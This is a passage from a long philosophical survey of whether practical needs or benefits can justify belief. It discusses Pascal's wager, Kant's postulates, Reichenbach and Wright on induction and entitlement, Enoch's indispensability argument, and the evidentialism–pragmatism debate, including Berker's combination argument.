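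Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith holds that in any decision there is some probability below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. This would rule out the mugger's offer, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be or why. In a large enough lottery, each ticket's chance of winning would fall below it, although one is certain to win. Patrick Kaczmarek describes a warlord who will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Giving her the wallet seems more reasonable than giving it to the mugger, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. Some philosophers would therefore ignore only far-fetched possibilities, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define them. An agnostic with a credence of 0.05 in God could not use a cut-off to dismiss Pascal's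 argument.

One could also limit how good a reward can be. Jackson and Rogers need something like this, because otherwise a religion could promise so much pleasure at each moment that it would be the best bet at almost any credence. They defend their assumption by comparing infinite pleasure in a single moment to eating an infinite amount of food at once, which seems impossible. This rules out infinite pleasure at a moment, but someone inventing a religion could still promise any finite amount.

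Hayden Wilkinson rejects the search for a limit and defends a view called fanaticism. On this view, for any finite good and any probability above 0, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller good for certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who denies this must either be implausibly afraid of risk or have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Hájek and Jackson regard the question as open.

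A defender of the wager who accepts fanaticism must also take promises like the mugger's seriously. A defender who rejects fanaticism needs a limit that excludes those promises but not the promise of heaven. The most principled limit is to require evidence that one promised reward is more likely to be real than another, but Pascal's premise was that reason could not provide any.

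## Can a belief be justified because we cannot do without it?

Pascal's wager depends on what a believer might win, and anyone can invent a larger prize. Kant's argument for belief in God, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), depends instead on what morality requires of everyone. He held that we have a duty we could not pursue without assuming that God exists, although nobody can know whether that is true.

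Kant starts from the moral law, which he thinks binds every rational being and is certain without religion. It commands us to promote the highest good, a world in which people are virtuous and as happy as their virtue deserves. Nobody can have a duty to pursue something impossible, so we must suppose that the highest good is possible. Good people are often miserable, and we cannot conceive how natural laws alone would match happiness to virtue exactly, so we must suppose that nature has a wise and powerful author who can do so. Becoming fully virtuous would also take longer than any human life, so we must suppose that we exist without end. And nobody could obey the moral law unless her will were independent of natural causes, so we must suppose that we are free.

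Kant calls God, immortality and freedom postulates, but he explains in the preface that freedom is a condition of the moral law itself, which we know. God and immortality are conditions only of the goal that the law sets us.

Kant allows us to postulate something only if theory can neither prove nor refute it and a duty requires it. A person who wants to explain the order in nature may also feel a need to assume that God exists, but she has no duty to explain nature, so her need supports only a hypothesis, which is at best the "most rational opinion for us men". In the earlier *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant had distinguished opinion, belief and knowledge. Someone with an opinion is aware that her grounds are too weak to convince even herself. A believer's grounds are enough for her, and her belief can be as firm as knowledge, but only the grounds for knowledge establish a claim for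 everyone.

Accepting the postulates does not give someone knowledge of what God is like, however, or allow her to use God to explain events in nature. Kant also thinks she has no duty to believe, since "a faith that is commanded is nonsense". Her duty is to promote the highest good, and her belief grows out of her commitment to it. Kant thinks it fortunate that we do not know more, because if we could see God and eternity clearly, most of us would obey the moral law out of fear, and our good conduct would have no more moral worth than the movements of puppets.

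### Wizenmann's lover

In an open letter to Kant in 1787, the German philosopher Thomas Wizenmann objected that needing something does not make it real. His example was a lover who concludes that the woman he loves must love him back, because he needs her to. The letter is translated in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason* (2024), a collection of background texts.

Kant agreed that the lover's reasoning is bad, but replied that the lover's need comes from inclination. Other people do not share that need, and it gives nobody a right to assume anything. The need for God, he argued, comes from the moral law, which binds everyone. We have a duty to realize the highest good as far as we can, so the highest good must be possible, and every rational being has to assume whatever makes it possible.

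This reply shows that the need is universal rather than a private wish, but a universal need can still go unmet. The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the highest good is possible only if God exists. Then someone who doubts that God exists should doubt that we have a duty to bring it about. Kant cannot object that she is giving up morality, because he holds that the moral law binds us without the postulates. She can keep her promises and help her neighbours while rejecting only the claim that morality sets us this particular goal.

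Kant also concedes that, although we cannot conceive how natural laws would match happiness to virtue, reason cannot prove that they are unable to. He therefore says that we can choose how to picture the highest good coming about, and that a moral interest decides the choice in favour of God. By his own account, then, the final step rests on a practical reason for belief.

Moral effort may also need much less than belief. A doctor can spend her life trying to wipe out a disease without believing that anyone will, as long as she is not certain that it is impossible. Even if she were certain, she would still have a reason to cure as many patients as she could. John Stuart Mill thought that in religion we may hope where we have no right to believe, and hope seems to be enough for the doctor.

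The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two modern versions of the argument that try to show that effort does need belief. Robert Adams argues that it is demoralizing to think the universe has no moral order, meaning roughly that nothing beyond human effort helps good outweigh evil. Demoralization weakens our moral motivation, which is bad, so there is a moral advantage in accepting that such an order exists, and he thinks theism gives the best account of it. Linda Zagzebski argues that trying to be moral is rational only if the chance of achieving a great good is not outweighed by the chance of making sacrifices for nothing. Given the human record, she thinks we cannot expect our efforts to succeed without a moral order.

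Adams relies on a psychological claim, but plenty of people who believe in no moral order are not demoralized. Zagzebski's premise is too strong, since a person who pulls a stranger from a river has achieved something whatever happens to the rest of the world. Both arguments also face a version of the problem of rival gods. A law of karma that rewards good deeds over many lives would be a moral order too, so a need for a moral order does not favour belief in God in particular.

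### If any method works, induction does

Many people live without believing in the highest good, but everyone expects the future to resemble the past. David Hume pointed out that we cannot justify this expectation by its past success, because doing so already assumes that past success is a guide to the future. The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach answered in the 1930s that we can justify using induction, the practice of projecting observed patterns onto new cases, without any reason to think it will succeed.

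He compared our position with that of a gravely ill patient whose doctor does not know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The patient should have the operation. The British philosopher Crispin Wright sets out the corresponding choice about induction in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014).

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
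| Use another method | Few true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |

Induction does better in one case and no worse in the other, so it is the better choice however unlikely the first case is. Unlike Pascal's argument, Reichenbach's needs no probabilities and no infinite reward.

The weak point of the table is its bottom right-hand corner, because nature could be haphazard in many ways, and in some of them a fortune-teller might predict events that follow no other pattern. Reichenbach answered that her successes would themselves form a pattern, so induction would lead us to trust her. This reply works if she has a long and steady record.

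But too many methods pass Reichenbach's test. Suppose we want to know how often a coin will land heads in the long run. Reichenbach's rule is to guess the frequency observed so far, and if there is a stable long-run frequency, these guesses will eventually come as close to it as we like. But so will the guesses of Bradley's stubborn committee member, whose opinion ten tosses barely changed. Reichenbach's argument gives us no reason to prefer his rule to the committee member's method after ten tosses or ten thousand. It also gives us no reason to project one pattern rather than another, since laws that change at midnight would fit the observations so far as well as laws that stay the same.

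The argument also justifies something closer to action than to belief. In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving with nothing to eat but strange, brightly coloured fruit. He should eat it, since he will die otherwise, but he has no reason to believe that it is edible. Wright adds that if you have no idea whether your only tape measure is accurate, you may use its results as working assumptions, but you cannot be confident that a table it measures at 1.75 metres is really that long. Someone who used induction only for Reichenbach's reason would have to treat every prediction as a mere working assumption, including the prediction that her next breath will not poison her.

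Wright at first thought this defeated Reichenbach's approach. He now thinks we can repair it by comparing trusting induction with not trusting it. A person who gets her beliefs from a method she does not trust is incoherent, so she must trust the method to benefit from it. People cannot simply decide to trust something, but they already trust induction, and Wright is asking only whether that trust is rational.

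### Beliefs that nobody can give up

The philosopher Thomas Reid relied on the fact that some beliefs are irresistible. We believe what we see and remember without needing an argument, and arguments against these beliefs cannot make us give them up for long. Thébert (2017), in *A permissivist ethics of belief*, suggests that Reid offers a way out of the stalemate between evidentialists and pragmatists, because people do not hold such beliefs for epistemic reasons.

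If a belief is irresistible, there is little point in blaming anyone for holding it. But a person with paranoid delusions may be just as unable to give them up, so irresistibility is not evidence of truth. Reid's better argument was that a sceptic who distrusts his senses still trusts his reasoning, though both are natural faculties with the same origin and he has no independent check on either. This makes the sceptic inconsistent, but he could become consistent by distrusting both.

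Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that doubt depends on certainties. In *On Certainty*, notes from the end of his life, he observes that we check the story of Napoleon, but not whether all the reports about him rest on forgery and deception. Someone who does a sum on paper does not doubt that the figures will stay as she wrote them. He compares such certainties to hinges on which our questions turn, and writes that "if I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put".

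Historians cannot do without the belief that the world did not begin five minutes ago with false memories and fake ruins already in place. A historian who seriously doubted it could not treat any document as evidence about the past, so no document could settle her doubt. Wittgenstein explains why historians never investigate the question, but a sceptic can reply that they may all be relying on a falsehood.

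### Trust without evidence

Wright turns the idea of hinges into a theory of when we may rely on a claim without evidence. He begins with a pattern that many sceptical arguments share:

1. My neighbour is groaning and clutching her leg.
2. She is in pain.
3. Some people besides me have minds.

Another person's groans support the claim that she is in pain, which entails that there are other minds. But groans are evidence of pain only for someone who already accepts that there are other minds, so the argument cannot give anyone a first reason to believe in them. The same problem arises when we infer from an apparent memory that there was a past, or from an observed regularity that there are laws of nature. The sceptic concludes that we have no right to any of these beliefs.

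Wright answers that the sceptic has shown only that we cannot acquire evidence for these basic assumptions. We may still have an entitlement, which is a right to accept something without evidence. He concedes that belief may require evidence, and calls this attitude trust. One kind of entitlement lets a person trust a presupposition of an inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end. For example, someone counting the books on a shelf presupposes that her eyes are working. She could have them tested, but she would then have to trust her eyes to read the optician's report.

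Another kind of entitlement covers what we need in order to make decisions. Anyone who chooses between actions must rely on claims about what each would lead to, and such claims are true only if nature has regularities that people can discover. Nobody can avoid making decisions, so we may trust that such regularities exist. Wright thinks this entitlement should also extend to the reality of the past, because we learn about regularities from records.

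Wright says we are permitted to trust the claims he counts as entitlements, but he does not say they are more likely to be true than not. He worries that uncertainty about these foundations may spread to everything we build on them, which he calls leaching. If I merely trust that there is a material world, I may also merely trust that I have hands. He replies that I can know I have hands, because my eyes give me good evidence if they are working, but I cannot know that I know it.

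Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this permission is merely practical, like Pascal's. Wright replies that Pascal appeals to our desire for happiness, whereas an entitlement serves our desire for true beliefs. But he sees that serving that desire is not enough. Suppose a demon will teach you powerful new methods of proof if you believe, without proof, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Believing it would lead you to many truths, but you would be breaking your own standards. Wright therefore adds that an entitlement must not require you to break them. Trusting a hinge does not, he argues, because nobody can inquire into anything without trusting something, so we cannot have evidence for everything.

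This is a strong reply to anyone who demands evidence for every claim. It shows that we must trust something, but it doesn't show which things we may trust.

### Is entitlement too generous?

Someone might try to predict the winners of tomorrow's horse races by rolling dice for each horse. This method presupposes that dice can predict races, but he has no entitlement to trust that presupposition because, as Wright points out, anyone can compare the predictions with the results. The comparison relies on eyesight and memory, which are more secure than the dice.

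The test fails for a supposed faculty that nobody can check. A man might claim to sense a realm of spirits that has no effect on anything we can observe. His reports are consistent, no observation contradicts them, and only the same special sense could confirm them. Wright answers that we may trust a faculty only where its subject matter is not itself in dispute, so we are entitled to trust that our eyes are working today, but not that there is a spirit world for someone to sense.

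This excludes the spirits, but it also excludes the material world and other people's minds, since a sceptic disputes whether those exist. Someone who believed that he alone had a mind could still predict how his neighbours would behave and plan accordingly. Wright sketches a further entitlement to some view of what the world contains beyond our own experience, because, he suggests, we could not otherwise think of our experience as experience of an independent world. He admits that this would not single out the things we actually believe in, and asks what would then prevent an entitlement to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods".

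So a rule that entitles us to the belief about the neighbours seems to entitle us to the belief in spirits too. Wright calls separating real entitlements from prejudices perhaps the greatest challenge that remains for his theory. One could limit entitlement to what everybody has to trust, which would favour the belief about the neighbours. But entitlement would then depend on what human beings are able to doubt, which brings back the objection to Reid.

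### Does deliberation reveal what exists?

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch draws a bolder conclusion from our needs in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) and a later book. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations cannot do without them. Enoch argues that we should also believe in whatever deliberation cannot do without, and that this includes truths about what we ought to do that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. His argument, which McPherson and Plunkett (2014) reconstruct in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, runs roughly as follows:

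1. If a project is rationally compulsory and we cannot pursue it without relying on a certain way of forming beliefs, that way of forming beliefs is a source of justification.
2. Deliberating about what to do is rationally compulsory.
3. We cannot deliberate without relying on the commitments we naturally make when we deliberate.
4. One of these commitments is that there are independent truths about what we ought to do.
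5. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths, unless we find a reason against it.

The fourth step is the most distinctive. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor, unlike someone picking one of two identical tins from a shelf, is trying to get the answer right. Enoch thinks this makes sense only if there is an answer to find. An opponent can reply that the person deciding is trying to find out what she most deeply wants, which is a fact about her.

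*Robust Metanormative Realism*, a thesis on Enoch's view, concedes that his argument begs the question against philosophers who deny that there are facts about what we ought to do. In the second step, for example, he calls deliberation rationally compulsory, which already means that we ought to deliberate.

McPherson and Plunkett argue against the first step. They imagine Hallie, who has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She ought to form the belief, but the threat does not justify it in the way that evidence would, because the threat has no connection with how he sounds. They argue that the need to deliberate also has no connection with truth.

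Enoch's principle doesn't apply directly to Hallie, because it concerns general ways of forming beliefs that everyone needs, not a single bargain. *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, which Enoch wrote with Joshua Schechter, uses the same principle to defend induction and other basic methods. The principle is more plausible for induction, because we need induction to find out about the world, and a method succeeds at that by reaching the truth. Deliberation, by contrast, could feel exactly as it does, and be just as useful, even if there were no independent truths about what we ought to do.

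The comparison with electrons has the same weakness, and Worsnip rejects it in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. If electrons are part of the correct explanation of what we observe, then electrons exist, but something we have to assume to deliberate may still be false.

### Must we believe that we are free?

The usual example of a belief we cannot do without is free will. Kant first argued that our actions only appear to follow from natural causes and really follow laws of reason. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* explains, this makes nobody responsible for doing wrong, since laws of reason would never lead to wrongdoing. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he argued from duty instead. In his example, a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may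 not be sure that he would refuse, but he knows that he ought to, and so that he could. *Kant's Demonstration of Free Will* discusses the common complaint that Kant falls back on assertion here. Someone who doubts that the man could refuse will also doubt that he ought to.

Peter van Inwagen gives a more recent argument, which is based on deliberation rather than duty. He asks us to imagine a man in a room with two doors, who knows that one is locked but not which one. The man can guess which door to try, but he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, because he does not believe that both ways out are open to him. If prior causes settle everything we do, only one course is ever open to us, so anyone who deliberates must believe that prior causes do not settle everything.

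Derk Pereboom, who doubts that we have the free will that moral blame requires, answers that deliberation requires only that a person not yet know what she will do and that she believe her deliberation will make the difference. The man in the room lacks that belief, since he does not think that deciding on the left-hand door would get him through it. Someone ordering dinner can meet both conditions while believing that earlier causes have already settled which dish she will choose, because they settle it through her deliberation.

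Pereboom argues that we can deliberate without believing that we are free in van Inwagen's sense. If he is wrong, we will keep believing it every time we make a decision, but we would do so whether or not it was true, so our inability to stop is not evidence that we are free. People might also behave worse without the belief, which experiments could test.

### Which of the five examples qualify?

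Nobody needs a view about whether Caesar had an even number of hairs, or a belief that the vanished galaxy still exists. But need matters indirectly in the case of the galaxy, because the evidence for it counts only if we trust that the laws we have observed also hold where we have not looked. That trust is one of Wright's best candidates for an entitlement.

Mathematicians rely on the standard axioms not contradicting one another. Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, their consistency cannot be proved from them, so any proof would have to use further assumptions. The consistency of the axioms therefore fits Wright's conditions well. The continuum hypothesis does not, because mathematicians get along without assuming that it is true or that it is false.

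Belief in God qualifies as indispensable only if Kant is right about the highest good. Plantinga defended the belief differently in *God and Other Minds* (1967). He argued that neither belief in God nor belief in other people's minds has a conclusive argument behind it, so if one is rational, so is the other. But many people have lost their belief in God and gone on reasoning, making decisions and treating others well, while almost nobody has lost the belief that other people have minds. If a believer could not give up her faith, this difference shows only that not everyone shares her need.

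Belief in other people's minds is the best candidate among the five, although Wright could not fit it into his scheme. Morality arguably needs other minds more clearly than it needs God, since it is hard to see how we could wrong a neighbour who had no thoughts or feelings. The case does not extend easily to bats. People have often done without believing that animals feel anything, and someone who wants to avoid hurting a bat needs only to think that it might feel pain.

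## Are practical considerations reasons for belief at all?

Many philosophers think that neither Pascal's argument nor Kant's could give anyone a reason for belief, even if Pascal was right about the benefits and Kant about the duties. In *An Application of the Erotetic View* (2022), Logins reports that evidentialists were a clear majority in epistemology until recently, and describes their dispute with the pragmatists as a stalemate.

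Suppose a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if you believe that Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. Your evidence favours even and odd equally, and nobody will ever find out which is right. You have a pill that produces the belief, so we can set aside for now whether people can form such beliefs without one. Evidentialists and pragmatists can agree that the money is a reason to take the pill, but they disagree about whether it is a reason to believe that the number was even.

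### Asking whether to believe

Someone who wonders whether to believe that kale is healthier than suet will normally think about kale and suet, not about the advantages of the belief. The question of whether to believe a claim seems to become the question of whether it is true. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", and Nishi Shah bases an argument for evidentialism on it. He holds that a reason to believe something must be able to lead a person directly to the belief when she is making up her mind, as a premise does. He argues that only evidence can do this, so only evidence can be a reason for belief. Shah imagines a husband who knows that he would be happier if he believed his wife was faithful, and who offers this as a reason to believe it. In Shah's view, the husband has not mastered the concept of a reason for belief.

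Thomas Kelly gives a similar argument about what happens when a belief stops being beneficial. In his example, an agnostic persuaded by Pascal's wager lives among believers until she sincerely believes in God. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power, so the belief becomes bad for her. She would probably go on believing anyway. Kelly concludes that she never based her belief on its benefits, since she would keep it without them.

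Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, replies that many ordinary reasons fail these tests. You might wear wool socks to go snowshoeing because they will keep your feet warm. The thought of warm feet does not directly cause you to wear them, because you first have to form an intention and open a drawer. If your feet get too hot, you keep wearing the socks until you can stop and change. Yet warmth was still your reason for wearing them. So a reason can work through intermediate steps, and taking a pill may be one of them.

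An evidentialist could say that, strictly speaking, warmth is only a reason for intending to wear the socks. Rinard answers with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Suppose someone offers you a fortune for intending today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a couple of hours, but you get the money even if you never drink it. Since you know you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, you cannot easily intend to do so today. The prize therefore does not lead directly to the intention, and Shah's test would exclude practical reasons for intentions too. But an evidentialist might welcome this result. She can say that reasons for an intention must count in favour of the intended action, just as reasons for a belief must count in favour of its truth, so prizes for intending would be as irrelevant as prizes for believing.

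Pragmatists can also question transparency itself. In *Equal treatment for belief* (2018), Rinard distinguishes reasoning about whether God exists from deliberating about whether to believe it. Someone who had learned that God does not exist could still ask whether she should believe in God. In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), Reisner points out that people do sometimes reason from benefits to beliefs. For example, someone on his deathbed may think that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate, and conclude that he will be reincarnated. This is bad reasoning if the aim is to find out what happens after death. But Reisner argues that evidentialists have to assume that all reasoning about what to believe aims at the truth, which is what they set out to prove. Pragmatists can also explain why people usually think about the evidence. True beliefs are usually useful, so someone who cared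 only about benefits would usually look for the truth.

### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a demon will exterminate the human race unless we admire him. The threat gives us a strong reason to try to admire him, but it does not make him admirable. Philosophers call the threat a reason of the wrong kind. Evidentialists say the same about the million dollars, which counts in favour of having the belief but has no bearing on how many hairs Caesar had. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (Lee 2024) quotes Jonathan Way, who says that reasons of the wrong kind are not reasons for an attitude "any more than fool's gold is gold". On this view, they are reasons to want the attitude and to bring it about.

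Rinard objects that this leads to conflicting instructions, because you cannot both take the pill and avoid having the belief it produces. Some evidentialists avoid the conflict by saying only that you should try to believe, since a person can try and fail. Rinard answers with a story about two mines, each with a captain and hundreds of miners trapped inside. A billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even, and the captains' evidence is neutral. Captain Merriweather tries to believe it and succeeds, so his miners live. Captain Bellwether tries and fails, and his miners die. If each captain should try to believe but should not believe, then Bellwether did everything he should have done and Merriweather did not, which Rinard thinks is backwards.

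The evidentialist can praise Merriweather for what he did and still say that nothing supports his belief. Similarly, someone who lies to save lives may act well even though what she says is false. But the evidentialist must then accept that a person can do exactly the right thing and end up with a belief that she should not have.

Lee agrees with evidentialists that, strictly speaking, there are no practical reasons for belief, but he argues that practical and epistemic rationality still conflict. In his example, John has an illness that he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, or 30 per cent if he believes that he will recover. It is practically rational for John to acquire the belief. But even a 30 per cent chance is too low to justify it, so the belief is epistemically irrational, and Lee argues that bringing it about is therefore epistemically irrational too. An evidentialist can reject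 this step by saying that epistemic standards apply to beliefs and not to actions, such as taking a pill that would produce the belief. Then both sides can agree that John should take the pill, and they disagree only about whether anything is wrong with his belief once he has it.

### Berker's argument from combination

Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues from cases in which the reasons on each side are equally strong. If you have equally good reasons to walk home by the river and through the city, you may take either route. But if the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, you have to stay neutral. In Berker's terms, reasons for action balance permissively and evidence balances prohibitively.

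Suppose somebody offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in Berker's office is odd, and $1,000 to disbelieve it. You may go either way, as you may with the two routes home. It would be strange if you had to stay neutral and lose both prizes. Berker thinks the best explanation is that the prizes are reasons for action, namely for bringing about the belief or disbelief. Pluralists, who think that both evidence and benefits are reasons for belief, need a rule for combining them, and Berker argues that the obvious rules give bad results.

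The simplest rule is to add up all the reasons for each attitude and compare the totals. If the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it each have a weight of 5, then belief and disbelief get 5 each and neutrality gets 0. If there is no evidence, but there is a prize for believing and a prize for disbelieving, each with a weight of 5, the totals are the same. So the rule gives the same verdict in both cases, although you should stay neutral in the first and may take a side in the second.

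Another rule is that practical reasons count only as tie-breakers, when the evidence is balanced. Berker objects that balanced evidence is not a tie but supports neutrality, so a prize for believing would override the evidence. The rule also gives the wrong result if you can earn $1,000 by believing and $1,000 by staying neutral. It permits both because the prizes are equal, but you should surely stay neutral, which pays just as well and also fits the evidence. Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books and given opposite answers. An extra cent for believing would not justify it, but an extra million dollars might. Berker thinks the amount required depends on how strong the friends' evidence is. If so, the evidence still matters once practical reasons are counted, which the tie-breaker rule does not allow.

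Under the threshold rule Reisner proposed in 2008, only evidence counts until the practical stakes are extremely high, and then only practical reasons count. In another version, we weigh the evidence first and then add the result to the practical reasons as one more, very strong reason. Berker constructs a third rule from Mark Schroeder's suggestion that balanced evidence creates an extra reason to stay neutral, and tests all three on the case of a person who will cause a disaster if she believes a claim p.

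| Her evidence | Threshold rule | Two-stage rule | Extra-reason rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours not-p | Disbelieve or stay neutral | Disbelieve | Disbelieve |
| Balanced | Disbelieve or stay neutral | Stay neutral | Stay neutral |
| Strongly favours p | Disbelieve or stay neutral | Disbelieve or stay neutral | Disbelieve |

The threshold rule gives the wrong result in the middle row. She should have stayed neutral before the threat, and a threat against believing p can hardly make it reasonable to disbelieve p. The other rules give the wrong results as her evidence for p improves. Under them, she should at first disbelieve p, then should not, and then, with still more evidence for p, may or even must disbelieve it again.

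Berker does not claim to have excluded every possible rule, and one rule handles these cases better. Evidence for p counts against disbelieving p, but a prize for believing p does not. The scores Pettigrew uses for James's argument reflect this difference. A true belief scores 1, a false belief −3 and neutrality 0, with any prize or penalty added in the same units, and a person should take the attitude with the highest expected score. When the probability of p is 0.5, belief and disbelief each have an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so she should stay neutral. If there is a prize of 10 for each, both score 9 and she may choose either. If the prizes are for belief and neutrality, belief scores 9 and neutrality 10, so she should stay neutral. In the disaster cases, disbelief scores 0.6 when the probability of p is 0.1, −1 when it is 0.5 and −2.6 when it is 0.9. She should therefore disbelieve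 p in the first case and stay neutral in the others, and more evidence for p never makes disbelief acceptable again.

This rule contradicts one of Berker's judgments, since it gives the same result however strong the balanced evidence is. Two conflicting reports leave the probability at 0.5, as does having no reports. The rule also needs an exchange rate between truth and money, and Berker could fairly ask where that rate comes from. These are drawbacks of pluralism, but they do not show that the two kinds of reason cannot combine.

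Other critics reject Berker's starting point, the contrast between how epistemic and practical reasons balance. *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons* (2021) argues that either practical reasons also balance prohibitively or epistemic reasons never do.

### Treating belief like action

Pragmatists can avoid the problem of combination by denying that evidence is a reason for belief in its own right. Rinard's version of this view, Equal Treatment, holds that the same general principles determine what we should do and what we should believe. If we should choose the action with the highest expected value, we should choose beliefs in the same way. Logins quotes a comparison that makes this attractive. If exercise would make Joseph happier, he has a reason to exercise, and it seems that Mary likewise has a reason to believe in God if believing would make her happier.

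Rinard adds that her view is simpler than evidentialism, which needs one theory for belief and another for action. She also considers it more unified than pluralism, because a pluralist must explain what evidence and benefits have in common that makes both reasons for belief. On her view, evidence usually gives us a reason to believe because true beliefs are usually useful.

Berker replies that even these pragmatists must explain why people with balanced evidence seem obliged to stay neutral. They can say that following the evidence is generally useful, so we have a practical reason to take whatever attitude it supports. But then they have in effect adopted the two-stage rule, with its odd results. A *Discussion Note* (2020) defends this pure form of pragmatism against Berker's argument.

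Equal Treatment also has stranger consequences. Suppose a historian found excellent evidence that Caesar had an even number of hairs, but knowing this would never be useful to you. On this view, the evidence would give you no reason to believe it. Rinard also accepts that a person could know something even though she ought to believe the opposite. Readers who find these consequences absurd probably think that evidence is a reason for belief whether or not it is useful.

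Some pluralists, such as Richard Feldman, accept both kinds of reason but deny that they combine. You have an epistemic reason to stay neutral about Caesar's hairs and a practical reason to believe, but there is nothing you ought to believe overall. *Reasons for Belief in Context* defends a related view, on which "ought" makes sense only relative to a goal. You ought to stay neutral if your goal is to believe truly and avoid error, and to believe if your goal is to get what you want. This removes the contradiction, but you must still decide which goal to pursue, and so whether to take the pill.

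Berker also argues against keeping the two kinds separate. If there are practical reasons for belief, there should also be epistemic reasons for action, such as a reason to look something up in a library. When two libraries are equally good, you may go to either, so balanced epistemic reasons for action leave you free to choose. Only epistemic reasons for belief require neutrality when they balance. This suggests that a prize for believing leaves you free to choose because it is a reason for action. Stephanie Leary, who defends pluralism, raises a related puzzle in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*. Pluralists who accept epistemic reasons for action must explain why those reasons matter so much to what we should believe and so little to what we should do. Pluralists who reject them must explain why practical reasons apply to beliefs when epistemic reasons do not apply to actions.

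In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal defends a limited pluralism on which evidential and practical reasons for belief are both genuine but do not usually combine, because they support different things. Evidence supports a change in confidence, and the stronger the evidence, the larger the change. If rain follows dark clouds only a fifth of the time, dark clouds are still a reason to expect rain, but they support a credence of only 0.2. A prize supports a particular state specified in advance, usually full belief. In the case of Caesar's hairs, the evidence supports a credence of 0.5, while the billionaire is paying for a belief.

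### Only when the evidence is balanced?

The tie-breaker rule appeals to people who dislike both extremes. It forbids the shipowner to believe that his ship is safe, and it lets James's listeners believe in God. But it is hard to defend against critics on either side.

A pragmatist can ask why practical reasons should count only when the evidence is exactly balanced. If a million-dollar prize is a reason to believe a claim when the chances are 50 to 50, it should still be a reason when they are 49 to 51. Otherwise the smallest piece of evidence could cancel a reason worth a million dollars. An evidentialist can ask why practical reasons should count even when the evidence is balanced. If the prize doesn't count at 49 to 51 because belief must fit the evidence, it shouldn't count at 50 to 50 either, since only neutrality fits balanced evidence.

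Reisner describes a game in which this second objection fails. A machine scans your brain to find out which number you expect to see next on a screen. If you expect a positive number, it shows half that number plus 1. If you expect zero or a negative number, it shows half that number minus 1. If you have no expectation, it shows 16. You know these rules. If you expect 28, the machine shows 15, and if you expect 15, it shows 8.5. You cannot stay neutral either, because you know it would then show 16, and as soon as you expect 16, it will show 9. Only two expectations, 2 and −2, come true. Before you adopt one of them, you have no evidence for it over the other, yet you ought to adopt one.

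Reisner concludes that evidence is not the only reason for belief, and thinks the game supports a limited role for practical reasons. If somebody offers you $1,000 for expecting −2, it is hard to see what would be wrong with choosing that expectation. But in the game, your belief makes itself true and you cannot reasonably stay neutral. Neither is true of the unknowable claims, since believing that Caesar had an even number of hairs does not change the number, and nothing prevents you from staying neutral about it.

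The tie-breaker rule is easier to defend when no evidence bears on a claim. If Avnur is right that nothing then counts against believing, someone who believed for a prize would not be going against the evidence. This might be true of the claim that God exists, though not of claims about Caesar's hairs. The defender of the rule must then show that nothing bears on God's existence, which believers and atheists who argue from evidence both deny.

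### When mistakes are costly

A traveller remembers that her flight leaves from terminal 7. If she has hours to spare, she can reasonably believe it without checking. If a mistake would make her miss her sister's wedding, she should probably check, although her memory is just as good. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment explain this by saying that practical stakes affect how much evidence is enough to justify a belief. On this view, Fogal explains, the stakes are not reasons for or against the belief. In the formula from the discussion of James, a greater fear of error likewise raises the threshold.

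On this view, the billionaire's prize still does not justify belief. Worsnip finds it "wild" to suggest that a bribe could change what a person's evidence justifies. Lowering the threshold would not change this, since a threshold low enough to justify believing that the number of hairs is even would also justify believing that it is odd. High stakes can therefore make a believer neutral, but they cannot justify taking a side when the evidence is evenly balanced.

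Pragmatists can explain the traveller's case without a moving threshold by saying that the risk of missing the wedding is a practical reason against believing. Leary gives a pragmatist argument against encroachment in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (2021). Quanbeck and Worsnip combine pragmatism with permissivism in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (2025). In one of their cases, a close friend has set out to get a PhD, which is difficult. If your evidence allows you either to believe that she will succeed or to stay neutral, your friendship can be a reason to believe it. On this view, practical reasons can favour one of the attitudes that fit the evidence, but they can never justify an attitude that doesn't fit it. This is more stable than the tie-breaker rule, but it does not allow you to believe anything about Caesar's hairs, since only neutrality fits balanced evidence.

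Archer gives practical reasons a smaller role, since he thinks they can be reasons to stay agnostic but never reasons to believe. He also holds that the same evidence can sometimes permit either belief or agnosticism, but he does not commit himself to the view that it can permit either belief or disbelief.

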